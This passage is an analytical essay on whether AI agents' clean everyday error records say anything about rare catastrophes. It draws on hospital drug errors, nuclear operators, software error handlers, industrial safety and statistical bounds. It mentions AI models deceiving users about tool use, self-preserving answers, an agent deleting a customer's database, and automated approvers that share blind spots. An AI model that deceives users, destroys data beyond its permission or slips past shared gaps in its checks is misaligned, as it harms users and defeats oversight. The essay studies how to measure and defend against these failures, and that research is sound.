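*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) traced 334 drug errors in 11 units of two Boston teaching hospitals from February to July 1993. Study nurses visited every unit at least once a day, asked staff about errors and read each patient's records. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists then interviewed the staff involved. The study counted only errors that injured a patient or could have done so, which left out errors such as a missed dose that made no difference.

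A drug passed through four stages. A doctor ordered it, somebody copied the order onto the unit's drug sheets, the pharmacy dispensed the drug and a nurse gave it to the patient. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's counts.

| Stage of the error | Errors | Caught in time | Injured a patient | Uncaught errors that injured a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 41 | 61% |
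| Copying | 40 | 13 (33%) | 2 | 7% |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 4 | 16% |
| Giving | 126 | 2 (2%) | 40 | 32% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 (27%) | 87 | 36% |

A pharmacist and a nurse usually handled a drug after the doctor ordered it, so they had a chance to catch the doctor's errors. When a nurse gave a drug wrongly, nobody was left to catch the error before it reached the patient. Nurses made 86% of all the catches in the study, but staff rarely caught the nurses' own errors in giving drugs. Even among wrong doses alone, staff caught 35 of the 50 that arose at ordering but only 2 of the 34 that arose when a nurse was giving the drug. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), a companion paper from the same project, reports that staff caught none of the errors made at this last stage.

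Part of the gap comes from how the team counted errors. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the team recorded an error when the drug was ordered, dispensed and given, because the pharmacist and the nurse could each have stopped it. A repeat entry at the last stage could never count as caught. But there were only 70 repeat entries, and even if all of them were at the last stage, leaving them out would raise that stage's share of caught errors from 2% to about 4%.

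These figures support premise 3 but are awkward for premise 4, because they suggest that the errors people rarely catch need not do most of the damage. Ordering errors and errors in giving a drug were about equally common, and staff caught nearly half of the first kind and almost none of the second. Yet ordering errors caused 41 injuries and giving errors caused 40, so an ordering error that nobody caught was about twice as likely to injure the patient as an error in giving a drug. Perhaps pharmacists and nurses caught the obvious ordering errors and missed errors of judgement, such as a poor choice of drug, which Leape and colleagues list among those most likely to injure.

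The study also contains no catastrophe caused by an error. According to the companion paper, 1% of the 247 drug injuries were fatal, and the reviewers judged none of those preventable. Errors caused a larger share of the serious and life-threatening injuries (42%) than of the milder ones (18%), so the errors that got through were not trivial. But the study cannot show how well hospitals catch fatal errors.

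Giving patients drugs seems to have remained error-prone. A later review, *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, cites an estimate that staff make errors in 19.1% of opportunities, about half of them with intravenous drugs, which no one can take back once they are in the bloodstream.

An AI system that drafts a prescription for a doctor to check is at the ordering stage, and one that adjusts an infusion pump by itself is at the giving stage. A hospital that moved a system from drafting prescriptions to adjusting pumps would lose the checks that gave the system its good record, as a company does when it cuts back on human review. This part of the finding should apply to AI agents, because it depends on when in the process an error occurs and not on anything specific to nurses. The percentages are less likely to apply, because doctors in these hospitals wrote most of the faulty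 orders by hand and pharmacists checked for allergies by eye.

### Slips and wrong diagnoses in nuclear control rooms

People in the same place at the same time also correct some kinds of error better than others. In 1984 David Woods studied nuclear plant operators in simulated emergencies and found that they caught their slips of action far more often than their wrong diagnoses.

A slip is an action that the operator did not intend, such as pressing the button next to the right one. It is easy to notice because the result differs from what the operator expected. A wrong diagnosis is harder to notice because it changes what the operator expects. Someone who believes that a pipe is leaking in one place will interpret the gauges in light of that belief. The operator then leaves out the correct steps and takes steps that would be right if the diagnosis were. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book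 that Woods co-wrote, compares this effect to a common mode failure, in which a single fault disables several safeguards at once.

The book summarises a review of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. The review found that when crews corrected a wrong assessment, the correction came mainly from a crew member who brought a fresh point of view. Pilots have similar trouble with cockpit automation. They tend to discover that they have misunderstood it when the aircraft does something unexpected, and seldom from the displays, so they usually start to correct the error only after it has had an effect.

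The book calls the time between an error and its harm the recovery interval. It quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who wrote in 1985 that recovery depends on whether people can observe the unwanted effects and reverse them. Together, the recovery interval, observability and reversibility come very close to premise 3. Researchers arrived at these ideas by studying people, long before anyone deployed AI agents.

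The book also describes how correction can hide an error. An automatic system may compensate for a growing fault so well that the people watching see only a slight drift. When the system reaches its limit, control collapses quickly. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept countering the uneven thrust while the crew dealt with the engine. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. Until then, an observer would have counted almost no uncorrected errors.

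AI agents also seem to have trouble correcting wrong diagnoses, since false beliefs persisted in Wang and colleagues' failed runs. The remedy that worked for nuclear crews, a fresh view from a colleague, may be harder to copy. A colleague has different training and experience and has been looking at different instruments, whereas a second copy of the same model has had the same training and may well misread the evidence in the same way. A different model or a person is a better source of fresh views, although no one has repeated Woods's comparison with AI agents to check.

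### When software mishandles an error it has noticed

Noticing an error does not help if the response is wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 failures from the bug records of five widely used programs that store or process data across many computers. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

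In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the program had noticed a problem that need not have been serious, but the code meant to deal with it, called an error handler, turned it into a disaster. Faulty handling played a part in only 25% of the other 150 failures. By these figures, about 82 of the 198 failures involved faulty handling, and 54% of those were catastrophic, compared with about 3% of the rest.

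In one case, a single computer with damaged memory reported that nearly every block of data it read was corrupt. The program accepted these reports without checking the stored copies, which were fine, and marked the data as lost for everyone. In another, a developer had left the note "TODO" where the error handler's instructions should have been. When the rare problem it was meant to handle occurred, the program took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

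These errors do not fit premise 3 neatly, because they were not hidden. Developers had anticipated the original problem in all but one of the catastrophic failures, and the programs usually recorded it in their logs. The hidden fault was in the handler, where it had no effect until a rare problem triggered it. Everyday use reveals little about a safeguard it never triggers, but testing can reveal much more. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error handlers would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. They also wrote a program that searches code for three basic mistakes in handlers, and it found 121 new bugs in nine systems that already used advanced testing tools.

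The sample leaves out every error that the handlers dealt with correctly, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so we can't calculate a correction rate from it. Their definition of a catastrophe also favours visible breakdowns. Only 1 of the 44 failures that gave users wrong results counted as catastrophic, because users who get wrong answers can still use the system. A study that ranked failures by harm might have found more hidden errors near the top.

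Software is the most like AI agents of these three fields, because many identical copies run in many places with the same faults. But ordinary programs are more predictable. About 74% of the failures would always recur given the same inputs in the same order, so developers could reproduce them, fix them and check the repair. An AI agent may respond differently to the same input each time, so one successful test of its shutdown procedure is weaker evidence that the procedure will work again.

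### Heinrich's triangle

People who point to a good everyday record often rely, knowingly or not, on an idea from factory safety. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers insurance company estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle, with the harmless accidents at the base and the major injury at the tip.

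The triangle combines two claims. The first, which hardly anyone doubts, is that minor accidents outnumber major ones. The second is that small and large accidents mostly have the same causes, so a company can prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Paper cuts far outnumber plane crashes, for example, but preventing paper cuts would not prevent crashes. A good everyday record is therefore reassuring only if the second claim is true.

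Heinrich's evidence is hard to check. The safety engineer Fred Manuele compared the editions of the book and reported that the wording of the claim changed between them and that the original case files had disappeared. The figure of 300 harmless accidents must also be a rough estimate, as few companies in the 1920s recorded accidents that hurt nobody. Defenders can reply that critics attack a cruder idea than Heinrich's own, because he applied the ratio to accidents of the same kind. On that reading, 300 harmless falls from ladders are a warning only about fatal falls from ladders.

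If the broader claim is right, minor and fatal injuries should fall together. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recordable injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers between 2009 and 2019, but the fatal injury rate among all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers in both years. The comparison isn't conclusive, because employers may have reported a smaller share of minor injuries in the later years and the mix of jobs changed. Still, about two-fifths of the deaths in 2019 were from transport accidents, and preventing back strains in warehouses doesn't protect drivers on the road.

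Figures like these led to research on what safety professionals call serious injuries and fatalities. Around 2010, the consultancy BST reviewed injury reports from seven large companies and found that about one in five of the injuries could plausibly have killed or permanently disabled someone. The method depends on people judging what might have happened, and the firm sells safety advice. But BST drew only the modest conclusion that a company learns more about deaths by tracking that fifth than by counting every injury. The same slip can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the hazards nearby.

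### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people. Operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire.

An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 on safety at BP's American refineries. It found that BP had mainly used personal injury rates to measure process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances contained and under control. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. The panel concluded that relying on them had badly hindered BP's view of the risk of a major accident, and that other companies had made the same mistake. BP also collected some figures that were relevant to process safety but had not understood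 what they implied.

The BP case shows that a company can have a good record on one kind of accident and be in serious danger of another. One refinery can't show that injury rates are useless as a guide to explosions. The panel examined BP because of the disaster, and other refineries with low injury rates have never had one. The refinery's own records held better evidence of the danger. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that most of the unit's 17 start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels. The refinery had not treated them as near misses, and they didn't count towards the injury rate because they weren't injuries.

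### The evidence for the triangle

The strongest support for Heinrich comes from US mining. Yorio and Moore (2018) used 13 years of safety records from more than 25,000 mining establishments and found that sites with more low-severity incidents were also more likely to have a death. The strength of the link depended on how severe the lesser incidents were and over how long a period they were counted.

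That is much better evidence than Heinrich's own, and it counts against the view that minor accidents reveal nothing about severe ones. But it does not establish that the two have the same causes. Some mines have worse rock or more dangerous methods, and they will have more incidents of every severity even if each severity has its own causes. The correlation is enough for an insurer choosing between two mines, but a manager who wants to prevent deaths needs to know whether fixing the causes of minor injuries will also remove the causes of fatal ones, and comparing sites can't show that.

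Aviation offers evidence both for and against judging the risk of disaster from lesser incidents. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared large US airlines in the early 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents tended, if anything, to have a lower passenger death rate. But fatal crashes are so rare that a few can decide such a comparison, and an airline that reports incidents conscientiously will look worse than one that doesn't. Specific incidents can be much more informative. According to *Behind Human Error*, before an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, other crews had made the same kind of error that caused the crash, mistaking which mode the cockpit automation was in. In at least one case the aircraft began an unexpected rapid descent, and the crew climbed away because an alarm alerted them.

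### When a good everyday record is informative

The studies disagree less than they seem to. A good record with small failures is evidence about large ones when both have the same cause and pass through the same safeguards. Mining incidents seem to meet this condition at least in part, and cockpit mode errors meet it well. Refinery injuries do not meet it, because falls and cuts have little to do with the level of liquid in a tower.

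Small and serious errors may share a cause more often in AI agents than in people. An agent that tends to assume large, old directories are unused will delete scratch files and the only copy of an experiment for the same reason. A count of wrongful deletions of every size would then be a fair guide to the serious ones. But if clumsy sentences outnumbered wrongful deletions a thousand to one, a count of all errors would be a poor guide, much as BP's injury rate was to the risk of a major accident.

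Yorio and Moore needed data from thousands of mines over 13 years to have enough deaths to study. A developer whose model runs in a million places at once could see rare errors within weeks, if customers report them. But a flaw in the model is present in every copy, while a rockfall in one mine does not cause a rockfall in the next. A record of staff correcting isolated errors, with time to handle each one, is therefore poor evidence of how they would cope if thousands of copies made the same error on one day and they did not have time to correct them all.

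AI's short history and frequent model changes weaken the evidence further. A mine in 2012 is much the same as it was in 2000, so its past incidents are relevant to its future ones. Developers often replace an AI model within a year, and the new one may avoid its predecessor's errors but make others. The safeguards' record still applies if they stay the same and the new model's errors are of a kind they have handled before.

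The record also has to include the safeguards that everyday work never uses. A company could record how often its agent tried to delete something that had no backup, and how often it succeeded. It could also trigger its emergency cut-off on purpose, as Yuan and colleagues recommend doing with error handlers, and time how long the agent takes to stop.

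## Estimating failures too rare to have been seen

A company whose agents have never caused a catastrophe can still calculate how common catastrophes might be. If each action independently has the same chance *p* of causing one, the chance of getting through *n* actions without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

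After 10 million actions without a catastrophe, the bound is 3 in 10 million. If the company's agents take a billion actions a year, the bound is 300 catastrophes a year. That doesn't make 300 likely, and the true number may be zero. But a company with a rate of 3 in 10 million would see no catastrophe in its first 10 million actions about one time in 20.

| Actions without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the rate | Catastrophes a year this allows, at a billion actions a year |
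|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |
| 300 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 (one a century) |

At a billion actions a year, the company would need 300 years to reach the last row.

Real records are usually weaker evidence than the formula implies. If the 10 million actions came from agents repeating the same 1,000 jobs, the record is closer to 1,000 independent trials than to 10 million. The estimate also holds only if the company would notice a catastrophe, and a slow or hidden one might not show up in the record for months.

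The bound also holds only if the work stays the same. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 of the past actions could have caused a catastrophe. The record then contains just 1,000 relevant trials, and the bound on those is 3 in 1,000. If the company now gives its agents more access, so that 1 in 100 actions could cause a catastrophe, the bound on all actions rises to 3 in 100,000 (0.003 × 0.01). The same clean record then allows up to 30,000 catastrophes a year instead of 300.

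### What testing can establish

Some industries set targets far stricter than such a record could support. According to Rabanser and colleagues, aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and sets looser targets for milder failures. By the same formula, showing a rate that low through testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

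In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. One failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

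Butler and Finelli assumed that testers feed the program inputs and check its outputs without looking inside it. They also assumed a constant chance of failure per input and tests that run no faster than real use. If that chance changed over time, estimating it would take even more testing.

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so the program improves. Butler and Finelli looked at whether testers could extrapolate from that improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each fault is rarer than the last and takes longer to find, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

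Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli showed that testers can't confirm this independence without the same impractical amount of testing. In their example, the versions fail together 1,000 times as often as independence would predict, yet a team could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

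In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued that showing a particular system has met the strictest requirements is often harder than meeting them. Combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but is not enough to show this. The standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

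The estimate therefore depends heavily on what people believed before the test. Someone who started by treating every value of *p* as equally likely should, after 10 million clean actions, put the chance of the next 10 million being clean at about 50%, and the chance of the next billion being clean at only about 1%. Someone who already had good reason to think *p* was tiny would be much more confident. The record is consistent with both views, so the argument has to be about whether there are good reasons to think *p* is tiny, such as the agent having no access to anything dangerous.

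Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would need only about 16 days to reach the same target. An AI agent that approves one payroll file a month may be hard to test that quickly, because systems that receive inputs rarely tend to take longer over each one, and somebody has to check every answer. Checking is particularly hard for AI agents, whose work often has no single correct answer.

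### Rehearsing a release

AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so they can test on a much larger scale than Butler and Finelli's engineers could. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts the replies that misbehave, for example by deceiving the user about having used a tool. After release, the researchers make the same count on real traffic and compare the two.

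They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. Their forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates, though for one kind of misbehaviour the real rate was 21 times the forecast. In a preregistered test, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were better for misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially.

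Such a rehearsal still relies on direct counting. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and a simulation of that size with no failures would only put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. Most of their tests used chat, which is easier to simulate than agents' work. An agent's next step depends on the files and services around it, and letting an unreleased agent use the real ones could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast.

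### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A model that gives a safe answer to a query may have had a small chance of giving a harmful one, and ordinary testing throws that information away. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures that have not yet happened. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical, and collect test queries that resemble those the model will receive in use.
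2. For each query, measure the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. Researchers can ask the same question hundreds of times and count, or calculate the probability of one particular answer from the model directly.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest chances.
4. Convert each chance *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
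5. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the result back to a probability.

Because the line is straight, the logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The table's figures are invented, with the first two chances treated as measured and the others as forecasts. As powers of ten, the chances are 10^−4, 10^−3, 10^−2.25 and 10^−1.69, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter from each row to the next.

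| Number of queries | Highest chance that any one query triggers the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |

Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably show nothing wrong. The forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would trigger the behaviour about once in every 50 runs.

The line is based on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest value follows one of three patterns as the sample grows. One of these, the Gumbel pattern, produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern and test it, but do not prove that it applies to language models.

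The method was tested on Claude models released in 2024, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with the actual riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the reported figure for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 was 86%.

The misses were sometimes very large. Across the main tests, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% of forecasts that came within a factor of ten are from the same tests, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, even if all the good forecasts were off by a full factor of ten. Still, the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, while a simpler alternative that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.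 Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.05 on average. But these questions, like the ones about chemicals, concern misuse and misalignment, so nobody has shown that the method works equally well for honest mistakes.

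Researchers could in principle estimate how often a failure too rare to have been seen would occur, provided that they can recognise the mistake in a model's output. They could not do this in the case Shah and colleagues imagine, where an AI system designs a compound without identifying its destructive properties. The output would look like a normal answer, so researchers would have nothing to count. Similarly, an agent's command to delete a directory looks the same whether or not a copy exists elsewhere.

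The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and that the ten riskiest test queries show how the tail behaves. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line by six powers of ten, about twice as far as the experiments did, since the line is fitted against the logarithm of rarity. Jones and colleagues call that only slightly more extrapolation, but their experiments didn't test whether the line stays straight that far.

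### Faster ways to measure small chances

Measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer by repetition takes tens of thousands of responses to a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer. It alters the internal activity of a copy of the model so that the copy gives harmful answers much more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings.

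The results show that a single safe answer proves little. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful questions harmfully in its most likely response. After 10,000 attempts at each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For another model, Phi-4, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings of one question raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A forecast could therefore be badly wrong if users phrase questions a little differently from the test's writers.

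Angell and colleagues measured a model's chance of failure on some questions and accurately predicted the highest chance among questions it had not yet received. But both groups came from one set of 7,725 reworded questions, split 30–70, so the second was little more than twice as large as the first. That is a much easier test than the hundredfold increases in the number of questions that Jones and colleagues attempted.

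Other researchers break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, first find the inputs that produce, say, the worst tenth of responses. They then search near those inputs for the worst tenth of that tenth, and so on. Three steps reach a 1 in 1,000 event, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. They needed as few as 200 responses to estimate how often models produced extremely long output. However, they built their inputs artificially from another model's vocabulary, and they say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

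These faster methods share that limitation. They can estimate the probability of a rare failure for a specified set of inputs, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that such failures cluster, which makes them easier to find. But a company also needs to know how often its own users and agents will supply those inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that failures negligible in training can become much more common when use changes after release.

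### Whether the largest disasters follow the pattern

In many fields, the sizes of harmful events follow a power law, meaning that events become rarer by a fixed factor each time their size grows tenfold. Earthquakes are the standard example. On one common view, a great earthquake starts in the same way as a small one and keeps going, so seismologists can estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from that of small ones.

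The physicist Didier Sornette argues that this does not work everywhere. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he used the name "dragon kings" for extreme events that are larger than the pattern of other events predicts because they have their own causes, such as a process that starts to reinforce itself. Paris, for instance, is much bigger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. Even a careful estimate based on ordinary events would be too low for a dragon king.

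Sornette, Spencer Wheatley and Benjamin Sovacool applied the idea to nuclear accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They found that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of an accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the distribution of costs developed an extremely heavy tail. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. The researchers thought even this heavy tail did not fully account for the largest disasters.

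The fitted tail makes an average unhelpful here. In a power law with an exponent of 0.5, accidents above 100 times a given cost are only 10 times as rare as accidents above that cost. Each hundredfold increase in size therefore adds about ten times as much expected cost as the one before, and the total has no limit unless something caps the largest accident.

AI shows signs of a similar change. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insuring AI agents, incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. The paper warns that if people make little effort to control the largest risks, losses could become so heavy-tailed that insurers could no longer protect themselves by selling more policies, because each new policy would add more catastrophe risk than its premium would cover.

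The dispute over dragon kings is hard to settle with data because there are very few of the largest events. Two or three disasters above the line could have special causes, or they could be ordinary members of a heavy tail. The records of small accidents may also be incomplete, which would change the line.

For AI agents, each view seems plausible for some errors. Accidental deletions probably range smoothly in severity, from scratch files to whole databases. A fault that makes thousands of copies of an agent fail on the same day, for example because they all misread 29 February, would not be on that scale. No gradual increase in small failures would come before it, and the method used by Jones and colleagues would miss it unless the test queries included that date.

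If the largest accidents do have their own causes, a developer has to look for those causes directly. Counting small accidents would not teach the developer enough about the largest ones, contrary to what supporters of Heinrich's triangle hope.

### Scoring near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A review group recommended the programme in 1978, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates its start to shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Its staff read reports from plants and inspectors and look for events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if more equipment had failed.

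They then score each event by mapping the failures onto a model of how an accident could develop. The score is the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability. In a simplified, invented case, a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the second generator fails 1 time in 100, and staff then fail to restore power in time 1 time in 50, the score is 1 in 5,000. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000.

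Staff can score an equipment fault even if it causes no incident. If a generator is out of order for three months, they calculate how much this increased the chance of core damage over that period. One of the 2024 precursors was a leak in a backup generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, caused by a failed gasket and listed as lasting 195 days.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that, of 63,005 events and conditions the NRC evaluated for 1969 to 2005, 262 scored above 1 in a million, 26 above 1 in 1,000 and 3 above 1 in 10. If each event had only the lowest score in its band, the scores would add up to about 0.36 expected core-damage accidents, with the top three events accounting for more than four-fifths of the total. Counting near misses without scoring them would have the same weakness as the average correction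 rate, because the three most serious events would barely affect a count dominated by some 63,000 minor ones.

An AI company could score its agents' errors in the same way. Suppose an agent deletes a live customer database and staff restore it from the only backup. If restoring a backup fails 1 time in 50 in drills, the error scores a 2% chance of permanent loss. Picking the wrong colour for a web page scores zero. In the average correction rate, each would count as one corrected error.

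A missing safeguard could score as highly as the deletion. Suppose agents try to delete something irreplaceable about once every 50 weeks, and a monitoring program normally stops 99% of these attempts. Switching the program off for a week raises that week's chance of permanent loss from about 0.02% to 2%, even if it turns out that no agent tries to delete anything.

To calculate such scores, a company would have to record several things that ordinary error logs tend to leave out:

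- what the agent could have reached with the access it had, as well as what it damaged
- which safeguards failed, which were missing and which one finally stopped the harm
- how often each remaining safeguard fails, measured by deliberate tests
- how long the error went unnoticed, and how long it would have needed to become permanent
- periods when a safeguard was not working
- the model version, so that staff can connect the same fault in different copies
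- the total number of actions, so that scores can be turned into a yearly rate

One company may see few serious near misses, so companies would also have to report their results to someone who could compare them. Nuclear plants have to report to their regulator. A company with a worrying score has an obvious reason to hide it.

The biggest difficulty is the accident model. Nuclear engineers worry mainly about one outcome, core damage, and have spent decades mapping the ways it can happen. AI agents do many kinds of work and could cause many kinds of catastrophe, some of which nobody has thought of. An error on a path missing from the model scores zero, so the method could overlook a dragon king, just as extrapolation does. A company could start with a few clearly defined outcomes, such as the permanent loss of customer data or an unauthorised payment above a set amount. It could then add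 a path each time an agent nearly causes serious harm in a way the model did not include.

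## Whether a catastrophe needs several errors in a row

Many people who doubt that AI mistakes will end in catastrophe think of accidents as chains of failures, as nuclear engineers do when they score near misses. They argue that one mistake is rarely enough. If an agent picks the wrong database to delete, the data is lost only if the agent has permission to delete it, a reviewer approves the command and the backup doesn't work. Each safeguard is another chance to stop the harm, so they are very unlikely to all fail together, even if each one fails fairly often.

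This reply doesn't contradict the numbered argument, which leaves open how often dangerous errors escape correction.

### DeepMind's reasons for expecting few severe mistakes

Shah and colleagues think it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could cause severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that affects humanity as a whole. They believe there are few settings in which a handful of actions could do that much damage unintentionally. Where attackers are a concern, defences built to stop someone searching for a weakness should also stop someone who stumbles on one. Where accidents are the main concern, as in heavy industry, safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They concede that this is partly because severe harm is a high bar.

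They expect four measures to keep the risk from AI mistakes low:

- Developers can make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- Governments and companies can keep AI out of settings with extreme stakes. The leaders of the United States and China, for example, have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- A "shield" can check that each action is safe before the system carries it out, as one did for an AI system that cooled data centres.
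- Developers can release a system in stages, moving to higher stakes as they find and fix problems, as with self-driving cars.

Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. In scientific research, an AI system might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. In military use, competition could push governments to deploy AI despite the risks, making it especially hard to keep AI out of the extreme-stakes settings where its errors could do the most harm.

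The point about attackers is strong where such defences exist, but many of them are meant to keep outsiders out. A company's own agent is already inside and has a valid password. Replit's agent, for example, deleted Jason Lemkin's database without having to break through any defences. Good security also limits what insiders can do, but a company has to apply those limits to its agents.

Greater capability also helps less when the problem is missing information. Doctors often pass on important facts by talking to each other, so an AI system that reads only the digital records may make a poor decision. A more capable system might know to ask, but only if it suspects that something is missing.

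### Four checks

Suppose an error must get past four checks before it does harm, and each check misses 10% of errors. If the checks fail independently, 1 error in 10,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Suppose that 1% of errors get past all four checks for the same reason. For example, every check might read only the text of a command when the danger is in a file that the command runs. Each check still misses 10% of errors if it misses that 1% and one in 11 of the rest (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 11 = 0.10). The share that gets past all four is 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)⁴, or about 1 in 100.

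| | Checks fail independently | 1% of errors defeat every check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that each check misses | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that get past four checks | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Errors that get past eight checks | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 100 |

A company can't tell from a good record on ordinary errors which column it is in. The record contains only errors that at least one check caught, so it leaves out the 1% that every check misses. Each check misses one in 11 of the remaining errors, independently of the others. The record would therefore look exactly like that of four independent checks with that miss rate, and the company would calculate that only 1 error in about 15,000 gets through (11⁴ = 14,641). A longer record of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Some of the missing errors might be discovered through the harm they did, but hidden errors could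 take years to surface.

One error can also make the next more likely. If each step in the computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had an independent 5.3% chance of being wrong, five given steps in a row would all be wrong about once in 2.4 million tries. If the chance rose to 58.1% after a wrong step, as they found, it would happen about once in 170. These figures don't measure the probability of a catastrophe, since most wrong steps lead nowhere near one. But they show how much we can underestimate the chance of several errors in a row by treating them as independent.

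### Checks with the same blind spot

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied automated approvers, which decide whether a coding agent may run a command. Most judge the text of the request and the command. However, the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a file in the project determines what the command does.

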